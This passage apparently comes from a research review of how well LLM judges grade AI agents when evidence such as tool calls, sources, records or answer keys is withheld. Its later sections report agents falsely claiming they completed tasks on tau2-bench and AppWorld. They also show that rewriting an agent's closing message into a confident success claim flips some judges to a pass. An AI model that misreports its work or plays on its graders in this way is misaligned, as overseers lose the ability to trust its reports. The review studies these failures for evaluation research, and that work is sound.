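In both views, every judge was better at telling good steps from bad ones when it could see the calls. Hiding the calls made some judges more generous and others less. In the view that stopped at the step, the two Claude judges flagged fewer steps overall when the calls were missing, and the other three flagged more. Claude Opus 5 flagged 2 of the 60 steps without the calls and 22 with them, while GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 45 without them and 27 with them.

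Claude Opus 5 looks lenient here only because the study treated an abstention the same as finding nothing wrong. It answered "cannot decide" both times on all 26 blank error steps, and at least once on each of the 27 blank correct steps. When the calls were restored, it never abstained on these steps. With the calls removed, Claude Sonnet 5 abstained at least once on 17 of the 30 error steps, and the other three judges did so on 3 to 6 each.

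Those three judges flagged most of the steps they could not see. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 20 of the 26 blank error steps and 22 of the 27 blank correct ones. Qwen3.6 flagged 19 and 17, and GPT-5.6 Terra 20 and 13. Luna flagged correct steps about as often as error steps, which shows that it was reacting to the blank. A test on the error steps alone would have credited it with catching 77% of them.

Xia and colleagues caution against reading the table as a ranking of models, because the five set-ups also differed in prompt wording, reasoning settings and the way the text reached the judge. The comparison within each judge is sounder, since only the tool calls changed. The 30 runs come from only 22 user requests. The researchers chose this pipeline because they had already found the fault. The restored text still lacked some information, such as the labels that link each tool result to its call.

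The missing calls also made hindsight seem much more helpful to the judge than it was. Without the calls, Claude Opus 5 raised 15 more flags on error steps and only 2 more on correct ones when it was shown the rest of the run. With the calls restored, the increases were 2 and 0. Most of the apparent benefit of hindsight had come from later messages that let the judge comment on steps it had been unable to read.

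### Transcripts with the middle or the end missing

Cutting the middle of a transcript can have far less effect. Im's main judge of customer-service agents first worked from trimmed transcripts, and Im later had it grade the 120 human-labelled episodes again from the full text, with the same model, prompt and settings. The verdict changed in 8 episodes, 5 from fail to pass and 3 from pass to fail. For a version of the judge that also had the company's policy document, the verdict changed in 5 episodes, 4 of them to a pass. Trimming had therefore reduced the number of passes by a net two or three out of 120, so if it had any effect, it made the judge slightly harsher. Two calls to this judge on the same input disagree in about 2% of episodes, so some of the changes may be noise.

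The plain judge's estimated rate of false passes fell from 39.9% to 38.5%, and the rate for the judge with the policy rose from 37.8% to 38.5%, both measured against the human labels. Im found no significant change in agreement with the annotators.

Trimming may have had little effect for three reasons. This judge passed nearly all failed episodes even from the trimmed text, which left little room for trimming to inflate its scores further. The software also marked where it had removed text, while Xia's blank steps were unmarked. And more than half of the episodes fell within the overall length limit, so they could lose only the ends of long tool results. The re-run shows that trimming did not cause this judge's leniency, but trimming might still affect the scores of a judge that would have used the missing text.

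Cutting off the end of a run raises a different problem, because a step's purpose may become clear only later. There is a hint of this in the blank-step study. With the tool calls restored, the five judges together flagged twice as many of the 150 correct steps when the run stopped at the step being judged as when they could see what followed (34 versus 17). Flags on the error steps differed much less (99 versus 92).

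Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, tested the effect directly in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator with tasks such as putting a heated mug on a table. They used six judges, three of them "decision models", which return a choice or a probability instead of written text. They started from moments when an agent stood at the destination with an object it had not yet heated, cooled or cleaned. They let the models carry on from there and kept the 167 runs that succeeded. The judges then scored the first action after the starting point on whether it made a useful contribution. The judges saw either the run up to that action or the whole run, with no label marking it as a success.

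All six judges gave higher average scores when they saw the whole run than when they saw only part of it. For JEV, a commercial decision model, the average rose from 0.41 to 0.59. But every run had succeeded, so an ideal grader would also have scored them lower on partial evidence. The experiment would have needed failed runs as well to show a bias.

The main explanation does not seem to be that a judge that sees the whole run guesses it succeeded and raises every score. Across 462 complete runs, JEV gave an average score of 0.66 to actions that achieved part of the task and 0.30 to actions that changed nothing. In the 167 successful runs, moving from the shortest view to the full one changed each action's rank within its run by an average of 3.3 places.

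In one run, the scores both rose and fell. The task was to put a heated mug in a cabinet. The agent put the mug in the cabinet unheated, took it out, heated it and put it back.

| Step | Action | Run cut at the action | With its immediate result | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Look around again | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 6 | Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 7 | Take it out again | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
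| 8 | Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 9 | Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| 10 | Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 12 | Put the heated mug in the cabinet | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

When the run was cut short, JEV scored the mistake at step 6 too high and the steps that corrected it too low. Adding the information that the cold mug was in the cabinet raised JEV's score for the mistake from 0.79 to 0.90, and the score fell only when later steps were included. The average score over all 12 steps rose from 0.51 with the shortest view to 0.62 with the whole run, so it does not show the fall at step 6.

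These scores measure credit for single actions, not whether finished work passes. The ALFWorld runs were also short, with at most 30 actions each. But a live monitor always sees only the steps taken so far, so it will tend to undervalue preparation whose purpose isn't clear yet.

### Answers that broke off

In all of these cases, the grader saw an incomplete copy of complete work. DeShong and colleagues have results for work that was itself incomplete. Two versions of their dental coaching model hit a length limit on 35 of 400 answers. The table compares the average scores of those 35 answers with those of the other 365 on three of the measures.

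| Judge | Instruction following, cut / complete | Relevance, cut / complete | Completeness, cut / complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.64 / 0.82 | 0.61 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.85 |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 0.69 / 0.86 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.63 / 0.99 | 0.63 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.27 / 0.96 | 0.44 / 0.98 | 0.83 / 0.85 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.71 / 0.99 | 0.48 / 0.99 | 0.81 / 0.78 |

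Most scores fell, and every judge gave lower scores for instruction following, but the changes varied widely between judges. Granite gave the cut-off answers almost the same relevance scores as the full ones, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored them slightly higher than the full ones on completeness.

Nearly all of the cut answers had already given their feedback and then run on into repeated, unrelated or invented material until they reached the limit, so they deserved low marks for relevance. Their fairly stable marks for completeness may reflect the feedback at the start. These results therefore don't show that graders punish missing text. The 35 answers were also far from a random sample, since all of them came from one of the two model families under test.

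### Why the average can move either way

Hiding an agent's steps raises the score of work whose faults lie in those steps and lowers the score of work whose soundness can be seen only there. The effect on the average score depends on the mix of faulty and sound runs. Mohammadi's August figures can be used to calculate it for mixes other than the one tested, assuming the six faults stay in equal proportion. With the steps in view, the judge passed 100% of sound runs and 14% of faulty ones. With only the reply, it passed 67% and 39%. In the test set, where 75% of runs were faulty, hiding the steps raised the overall pass rate from 36% to 46%. If only 5% of runs were faulty, it would lower the pass rate from 96% to 66%. The two effects cancel when about 58% of runs are faulty. A judge with these pass rates would therefore appear to inflate a poor agent's scores and deflate a good agent's.

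Scores also depend on the judge's default when evidence is missing. Without the calls, Claude Opus 5 abstained and GPT-5.6 Luna ruled against the agent, while the Qwen2.5 judge that saw only the reply changed its default between software versions. None of these studies supports a general rule that hidden steps inflate scores. The results are much more consistent on the judge's ability to tell good work from bad, which fell in both experiments that removed evidence the judge needed and could use.

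Mohammadi's judge was small and worked in one simulated environment, but even a stronger model can't tell two runs apart when its inputs are identical. Larger tests suggest that stronger models also struggle in less extreme cases. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, compared five grading systems on 2,586 human-labelled criteria from 100 long personal-assistant runs. They scored how well each system found the criteria that the agent had not met, using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, a system that read only the agent's response scored 0.65, while three systems that could inspect the final state of the environment scored between 0.92 and 0.96. The response-only system never exceeded 0.70 with any of the eight models tested. However, the systems also differed in design,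 and a fourth system with access to both the state and the steps scored only 0.52, so access alone doesn't explain the gap.

*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. It kept the model and the definitions of harm fixed and varied what the judge could inspect. Among 127 runs in which an agent had caused real harm, a judge that read the agent's steps missed 51. A judge that could not see the steps but could search the environment missed 28. The second judge also wrongly flagged 14 of 86 harmless runs, compared with 6 for the first. So hiding the steps did not make the judge more lenient when it could examine the environment instead. A judge given both missed more harm than the judge given only the environment. Seeing the steps also made it search less, with about 13 tool calls per run instead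 of 24 in one of the environments.

Other experiments also found that giving a judge more evidence doesn't always help. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, a judge that read the transcript missed 12 of 27 safety failures. When it also had the server's complete audit logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms, up from none. *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (2026) reports that the vision model Qwen2.5VL judged phone-app runs with 82% accuracy from the last screenshot alone, but 58% from the raw sequence of screenshots and actions. It did better than with either when another stage first worked out what each step had achieved.

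Results from one environment are a poor guide to results in another. In Setia and colleagues' tests, the judge that read the trajectory caught 68% of the harm done through a command line, 67% on a desktop computer and 23% in a web browser. The text of a command shows what it does, but the record of a click may not show what changed.

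## Do scores rise when the source, the records or the question is withheld?

A grader can read every step an agent took and still lack the evidence to check a claim in the reply. It may need the document the claim is based on, an up-to-date register, the original question or a correct answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) ran the same judges on seven public datasets and changed only what the judges saw.

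Kumar and colleagues call a judge without the source material "blind" and a judge with it "informed". In one of their cases, a user asks for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The system retrieves three passages and replies that, based on them, the cost can't be determined. Human annotators had marked this reply as contradicting its source, since one passage gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, possibly rising to $400 or $500. The blind judge, given only the reply, found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the same judge was also given the passages, it flagged the reply and cited the price range.

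### Missed errors and false alarms

The false pass for the house reply is an example of leniency, but in most of these tests the blind judges were also too harsh.

Kumar and colleagues report a test in which judges decided whether a document supports a claim. The 1,100 claims came from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of fact-checking datasets with human labels. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsupported claims flagged and the share of supported claims accepted, and chance is 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Their discrimination, which is twice balanced accuracy minus 1, therefore rose from at most 0.17 to at least 0.55.

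A judge that hasn't seen the document can only guess from general knowledge, so some gap was inevitable. The comparison between judges is more informative, because the best blind judge scored far below the worst informed one even though Claude Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kumar and colleagues caution that three judges cover a narrow range and don't establish how well a blind judge could do.

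Hiding the document raised the share of supported claims wrongly flagged from 15% to 43%. Together with the balanced accuracies, these rates imply that it also raised the share of unsupported claims passed from a little under 30% to a little over 40%. The overall pass rate fell slightly.

The shift towards harshness is much stronger for news summaries. The FRANK dataset labels each sentence of a summary as correct or wrong, and the judge looked for errors under four conditions. In the third row, the share of wrong sentences flagged is inferred from the balanced accuracy.

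| What the judge saw beside the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.13 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.54 |
| A reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.10 |
| The article and a reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.24 |

The judge passed roughly 13% of all sentences without the article and 42% with it, so hiding the source lowered the scores. It missed fewer errors without the article only because it flagged far more sentences. Part of this harshness comes from the method, in which the judge read each summary three times and a flag counted if it appeared in any reading. That rule adds more false alarms for a judge that flags often. The LLM-AggreFact test used a majority vote instead.

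The share of errors a blind judge misses is harder to measure on RAGTruth, the dataset that contains the house reply, because it depends on what counts as finding an error. When a small model decided whether each complaint identified a marked error, the share found rose from 65% without the source to 91% with it. When a complaint only had to quote text that overlapped a marked error, the blind judge found 95% and the informed judge 92%, because the blind judge quoted so much of each answer. The difference in false alarms is clearer, with the blind judge making 12.4 complaints per error-free answer and the informed judge 7.5.

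Giving the judge the source helps most when the evidence of an error lies outside the answer. Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 types of error by where that evidence is found. Access to the source raised the rate of errors caught by an average of 21 points when the evidence was entirely outside the answer, but lowered it by an average of 10 points when the evidence was entirely inside. The losses came largely from translations out of English, where the judge found fewer errors once it had the original sentence.

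### The wrong kind of help

Reference answers can lead a judge to reject correct work, as the last row of the FRANK table shows. When the judge saw a correct, human-written reference summary beside the article, it wrongly flagged 70% of correct sentences, up from 31% without the reference. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge compared the two summaries instead of searching the article. Two good summaries can select different facts, so a true sentence that the reference leaves out would then look unsupported.

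Reference answers worked well where each question had a single correct answer. On question-answering items from HaluEval, balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither source nor reference, 0.852 with the source and 0.919 with the reference alone. Correct answers usually repeat the reference, which explains part of its advantage.

Giving the judge the source for a different RAGTruth question also did harm, raising false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The judge caught more of the real errors too, but mainly because it flagged more text. Hiding the right source among ten irrelevant documents did much less harm and lowered the share of real errors caught by at most 5 points.

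The judge also found almost as many errors when it saw only part of the right source. On 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues gave it the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text. It found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% from the full source. But false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the result missed the target they had set in advance. When they removed those sentences and kept the other 89%, false alarms nearly tripled.

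That was one of many failed predictions. The paper made 83 testable predictions and tested 81. Only 32 met their numerical targets, although 50 went in the predicted direction. The contrast between blind and informed judges held up well, but most of the quantitative predictions failed. These were drawn from the authors' theory, which treats a judge as a kind of control system. The predictions were kept in a private repository with no outside timestamp, and all three authors work at the company Hosho. The paper also found that when systems revised their work on a blind judge's advice, the work sometimes got worse.

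### A register with missing entries

An incomplete register can mislead a judge in a way that having no documents does not, because the judge may take a missing entry as a sign that nothing is wrong. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with RFCs, the numbered documents that set out technical standards for the internet. A newer RFC can replace an older one, and the publisher's index records each replacement.

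For each of 48 cases in which a newer RFC replaced an old one, they wrote an answer that wrongly cited the old RFC after it had been replaced. They also wrote correct answers that a careless judge might flag. Some cited an old RFC for a date when it was still in force, and others cited an old RFC that a newer one had updated but not replaced. The judge saw the title, date and abstract of both RFCs, with any sentence announcing the replacement removed. In most conditions it also saw a line from the record giving the cited RFC's status.

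With the complete record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors. Shah and colleagues then deleted 24 randomly chosen replacements from the record, so the lookup reported those old RFCs as "in force". The table shows how many of the 24 affected errors each judge caught, followed by how many of the 48 answers citing updated RFCs it wrongly flagged.

| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labelled an unverified note | With a warning that the record is incomplete |
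|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 / 6 | 1 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 18 / 4 | 22 / 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 / 8 | 9 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 24 / 10 | 23 / 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 / 9 | 9 / 4 | 11 / 5 | 17 / 9 | 17 / 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 5 / 1 |

Every judge caught fewer of these errors with the damaged record than with no record at all. When they missed one, they nearly always passed the answer without raising any objection. This was true of all 23 of Gemini's misses, all 15 of GPT-5.5's, all 24 of Gemma's and 13 of Claude's 15. The abstracts often gave good evidence of a replacement, and the judges had used it when they had no record.

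The false statement "in force" can't be the whole explanation, because the true line "no replacement recorded" brought back few of the lost catches. The judges seem to have treated a missing entry as proof of no replacement, which is sensible only if the record is nearly complete. If a judge is 95% sure from the abstracts that an RFC has been replaced (odds of 19 to 1), and the record omits half of all replacements and lists no false ones, a missing entry halves the odds and the judge should still be 90% sure. If the record instead omits only one replacement in a hundred, the probability falls to 16% and the judge should pass the answer. The basic prompt called the line an "amendment record lookup" and gave no sign of gaps, so trusting it was defensible.

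The results of relabelling the record fit this explanation for three of the judges. Calling the line an unverified note, or warning that the record was incomplete, restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, although Claude's improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Gemma recovered at most 5 of its 13 lost catches. False alarms on updated RFCs also returned, even though the record was right about every one of them. Shah and colleagues conclude that the judges mostly went back to relying on the abstracts instead of weighing the two kinds of evidence case by case.

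The warning still helped overall. Across all 48 errors and all 48 updated RFCs, Gemini's share of errors caught minus its share of false alarms was 0.77 with no record, 0.52 with the damaged record and 0.83 with the damaged record plus the warning. In the same order, GPT-5.5 scored 0.79, 0.69 and 0.81, Claude 0.58, 0.60 and 0.71, and Gemma 0.52, 0.48 and 0.58. All four judges did best with the warning, when they could still use the surviving half of the record, though the gains over having no record were small.

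A judge that passes work without mentioning a conflict between the record and the evidence may or may not have detected it. In an extra test, Shah and colleagues let judges report such conflicts. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 affected errors, so it had often detected the conflict but not reported it when the reply format had no place for it. Gemma reported a conflict three times, GPT-5.5 twice and Claude never.

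Deleting a second random set of entries again reduced every judge's catches, but the size of the drop depends on which entries are deleted. In a smaller pilot, Claude kept 10 of the 11 catches it had made without a record. The test also covers only one collection, in which a new RFC often repeats most of the old one's abstract. A contract amendment may look nothing like the contract it changes, which would give a judge fewer other clues.

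### Scoring without the question

A blind judge's balanced accuracy on HaluEval rose by 0.145 when the question was withheld, although Kumar and colleagues had expected it to fall. The judge flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it saw only the answer. These figures imply that the share of wrong answers it caught also fell, by about 5 percentage points. The judge was therefore more lenient without the question, but most of the extra passes went to correct answers. The question may have prompted the judge to recall its own answer, often a wrong one, and grade against that. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the missing question may not explain the whole change.

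The best-known result for reward models comes from Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. They used a reward model to score worked solutions to maths problems, then scored them again with the problem statement deleted. Deleting the problem generally changed the scores less than deleting half the solution's steps, pairing the solution with another problem or altering the numbers in the question. They measured only the absolute size of each change, so their results can't show whether scores rose or fell.

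They also tested whether the reward models could still choose good solutions. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked one. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved across four maths benchmarks. An outcome reward model learns from whether final answers are right, while a process reward model learns from labels on individual steps.

| Solver and reward model | No selection | With the question | Question removed | Question swapped |
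|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, outcome reward model, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, process reward model, best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues describe the loss from removing the question as minor, but in these three cases it removed between a fifth and three tenths of the benefit of using a reward model. The loss could hardly have been large in the first case, because selection gained only 2.1 points to begin with. The models could keep most of the benefit because a worked solution usually repeats the numbers in the problem, and a grader can check its arithmetic and logic without seeing the original wording.

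Swapping the question is a different test from withholding it, because the grader then sees false evidence. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models differ widely on this test. Scores from one process reward model fell sharply, while those from another stayed high.

Best-of-N tests like those of Xu and colleagues, which choose among answers to one question, also can't show whether removing the prompt shifts all of that question's scores equally. Such a shift would matter to a developer who wants to keep the best 30% of responses from a large mixed dataset, because scores must then be comparable between prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested for this by replacing 378 prompts, each with four human-rated responses, with the same generic instruction and rescoring the responses. The correlation between a prompt's average score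 and its average human rating ranged from 0.40 to 0.58 across models with the real prompts, and from −0.03 to 0.15 with the generic instruction. Without the real prompts, the models had largely lost the ability to identify which prompts had drawn good answers.

### Judges without the correct answer

A judge with no answer key may still be able to solve the problem itself. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of LLM judges, found them weak at marking maths. It proposed that the judge write its own solution first and use it as a reference.

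In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), five judges marked answers to school maths problems without a key. The answers came from the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, in a format that suppressed its reasoning, so only about 21% were right. The judges passed between 48% and 76% of the wrong answers, and their discrimination ranged from 0.21 to 0.38. A panel of three judges from different companies that passed an answer only when all three agreed still passed 44% of the wrong ones. If their mistakes had been independent, the panel would have passed 24%.

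Many of these judges could have solved the problems. Even when the prompt told a judge to work out the answer and compare, it passed 72% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review, it passed 1.2% of wrong answers, although the answer under review was still visible. Zhou concludes that the visible answer had anchored the judge by shaping its supposedly independent solution.

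There is a simple limit on false passes for a judge that really does answer independently and accepts only exact matches. It can pass a wrong answer only if it has produced the same wrong answer itself. Its false-pass rate on wrong answers therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems:

false-pass rate ≤ 1 − (share of those problems the judge solves).

Zhou's judge solved about 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at 7%. A rate of 72% is far above that, so the judge can't have been answering independently. The method works less well with a less able judge, because a judge that gets a problem wrong will also fail a correct answer to it. It also needs questions with one clearly stated answer.

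Strong models can grade well without an answer key on problems they can solve. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) covers 1,151 answers to school and textbook physics questions. Without a solution, Gemini 3 Pro's marks had a rank correlation of 0.845 with human marks. With a deliberately false solution, the correlation fell to 0.744, and judges sometimes gave almost no marks to correct answers. But *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges often fail to follow a supplied answer that conflicts with the one they would have given.

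A judge cannot answer some questions by reasoning alone. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a whole class of devices. They calculated the correct answers from a database of 45,441 device records. Six versions of a question-answering system, most of which could search the literature, produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. Three judges marked these answers with the answer key, with the material the system had retrieved, or with only the question and answer.

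| Judge and what it saw | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers failed | Accuracy it reported | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, answer key | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, neither | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-14B, answer key | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B, retrieved material | 30.1% | 40.9% | 36.0% | 0.29 |
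| Qwen3-14B, neither | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B, answer key | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B, retrieved material | 25.6% | 44.5% | 31.7% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-8B, neither | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% | 0.20 |

When given neither the key nor the retrieved material, the two small judges put accuracy at more than twice its true level. Claude's average stayed close to the truth only because its errors cancelled out. It failed nearly a third of the correct answers and passed about a tenth of the wrong ones, which were far more numerous. If 80% of the answers had been right and its error rates had stayed the same, Claude would have put accuracy at about 58%. Like Mohammadi's reply-only judge, it would therefore have deflated a strong system's scores.

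The retrieved material did not improve Claude's ability to tell good answers from bad ones. Claude received at most eight passages per question, which is too few to establish a median across hundreds of papers. Given only those passages, the informed judge of Kumar and colleagues would still lack the information it needs. Having the judge answer the question first would probably not help either, since it would need the same database to work out its own answer.

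The small judges' errors also varied so much between systems that they reversed the ranking of the six. Without the key or the retrieved material, both judges ranked first the system that answered from memory, which was right only 4.2% of the time. Qwen3-8B passed 91.3% of that system's wrong answers. Claude passed 46.6% of the wrong answers from the best system, which queried the database directly, and reported its accuracy as 66.4% when the true figure was 52.6%. Seeing the queries and their results helped Claude spot faults such as a mean calculated in place of a median, but it still passed 26.0% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.8% when it had the answer key.

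## Why do graders pass failed work even when they see the whole transcript?

When Im gave the main judge full transcripts instead of trimmed ones, it still passed nearly every failed episode. This suggests that some false passes come from how graders use evidence, regardless of how much they see.

That explanation is hard to test because, as You and colleagues point out, even a whole transcript can omit parts of the environment state. *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents that operate desktop software, gives the example of an agent that types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. The mistake is tiny on screen, but a program that reads the spreadsheet's contents can detect it.

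### Claims that the database contradicts

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) collected 9,876 runs by eight models from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Im also used. The benchmark marks each run as a success or a failure by comparing the final environment state with the correct one, and 1,730 of these runs failed.

Advani sorted the failures by using software to search the agent's last message for phrases that claim completion, such as "successfully" or "all set", and phrases that admit failure or hand the customer over, such as "I cannot". Messages with only the first kind counted as false successes, and those with only the second kind counted as honest failures. The rest were ambiguous.

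| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

The 616 false successes make up 6% of all runs. They ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose written reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

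*τ²-Bench* explains that in the telecom domain, the simulated customer can also act on the shared system. Advani suggests that this independent check may discourage false claims. But telecom is the only such domain, with 15 false successes, so other differences between the domains could be responsible.

A human reader agreed with the software's labels on 91.5% of a sample of 200 failures. But the phrases can't show what went wrong. For example, an agent that breaks the airline's policy by cancelling a booking, then truthfully reports that the booking "has been cancelled", also counts as a false success because it failed the task.

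In Advani's other benchmark, AppWorld, agents carry out tasks in personal apps, such as email and payments, and finish by recording "success" or "fail" in a database, so their messages don't need interpreting. Advani kept the two agent designs that sometimes recorded a failure. Of the 1,879 failed runs in which they recorded a verdict, they recorded "success" in 1,425, or 75.8%. They recorded 2,014 successes in total, so 71% of their success claims were false. The underlying models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are much older than those in the tau2-bench data.

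*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026), a very small study, re-checked ten claims by agents that they had fixed a problem and found that 40% of the claims about code changes were false.

### The effect of the closing message

Advani tested five LLM judges on roughly 95 false successes and 105 true successes from tau2-bench. Each judge decided whether the agent had completed the task and gave a confidence level, which Advani converted into a score for how likely the run was to have failed.

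The results use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on where the judge sets its pass mark, so a judge whose only fault is leniency can still score 1.

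| Judge | Whole transcript | Task specification added | Checklist added | Told to go turn by turn | Closing message removed | All agent messages removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.458 | 0.521 | 0.545 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.632 | 0.576 | 0.590 | 0.640 | 0.605 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.528 | 0.538 | 0.500 | 0.534 | 0.479 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | n/a | 0.517 | 0.535 | 0.551 | 0.545 |
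| o3-mini | 0.478 | n/a | 0.522 | 0.513 | 0.554 | 0.550 |

No judge scored above 0.65. The test was hard because it left out failures that the agent admitted, which a judge could have spotted from the admission. All five judges also date from 2025 or earlier.

Removing the agent's closing message gave the best result, raising Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.576 to 0.640. GPT-4o and o3-mini also improved, Llama barely changed, and DeepSeek-R1 got slightly worse. With about 200 runs, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so any one of these changes could be chance. But an ideal grader would not improve by seeing less, so if the improvement is real, the judges were giving the agent's claim more weight than it deserved.

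Advani also compared false successes with honest failures. In 70% to 82% of pairs, depending on the judge and prompt, the judge rated the honest failure as more likely to have failed. Advani calls this "anti-correlated with truth", but both groups failed, so neither order is correct. A grader that can't check the work would be right to treat an admission as good evidence of failure, but one that can should give both groups high failure scores.

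In a more direct test, GPT-4o rewrote only the closing message of 50 honest failures, turning it into a confident claim of success. Of the 45 with explicit signs of failure, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as judges, each changed their verdict from fail to pass on 11, or 24%. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) likewise found that changing only an agent's stated reasoning can sway judges.

### Did the judges already have the information?

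Adding the task specification to the whole transcript raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.576 to 0.632. It also helped GPT-4o, but not Llama. Advani's main evidence that "judges do not lack information, they fail to use it" is that Claude scored 0.640 without the specification. But that score comes from a prompt with the closing message removed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the specification.

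A score of 0.632 is still poor for a judge with the specification, because the specification lists the expected actions and the judge could do much of the grading by comparing that list with the tool calls in the transcript. This poor score supports Advani's conclusion better than the comparison in the paper does. However, Advani shortened tool results to 300 characters when preparing transcripts for other software, and the paper doesn't specify whether the judges received the shortened text.

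Errors in the benchmark could also make judges look worse than they are. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the airline part of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, lists known problems with 24 of the 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys and keys that require the agent to break the policy.

Im's human labels imply that about 24% of the episodes tau2-bench marked as failed were handled correctly, and about 13% of those it marked as passed were not. If Advani's labels have the same error rates, and the errors are unrelated to the judge's scores, correct labels would raise the best AUROC from 0.64 to roughly 0.72, which is still far from reliable.

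Advani's other argument relies on simple detectors, which classify runs mainly by counting words and phrases. They reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks absent from their training data. This seems to show that the text contained useful evidence the judges missed. But the detectors and the labels share vocabulary, since several of one detector's strongest clues, such as "has been", "successfully" and "i cannot", are phrases that also defined the labels.

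When Advani removed the detector's 30 strongest clues, its AUROC fell by only 0.001. A detector trained on everything except the closing message scored 0.924, and one trained on the closing message alone scored 0.934. These results rule out the simplest form of the objection, but the detectors may rely on other shortcuts. Telecom runs make up 44% of the true successes and only 2% of the false ones, so a detector that only recognised telecom conversations would score about 0.71. When Advani trained detectors on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, the average score fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, not far above the best judge's.

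The AppWorld test avoids shared vocabulary because the labels come from the database and the detector receives only the sequence of software calls. The detector scored 0.95 and the best judge scored 0.54. However, every run in that comparison had failed. The test was to separate agents that claimed success from those that admitted failure, so it doesn't show whether either method can tell failed work from good work.

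Advani also reports that when each method could flag 10% of runs, the detector found 72% of false successes and the best judge found 13%. This comparison unfairly favors the detector because, going by the published figures, about 7% of its test runs were false successes, compared with nearly half of the judge's. Even a perfect judge that could flag only 10% of its runs would have found little more than a fifth of the false successes.

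### Changes that the policy forbade

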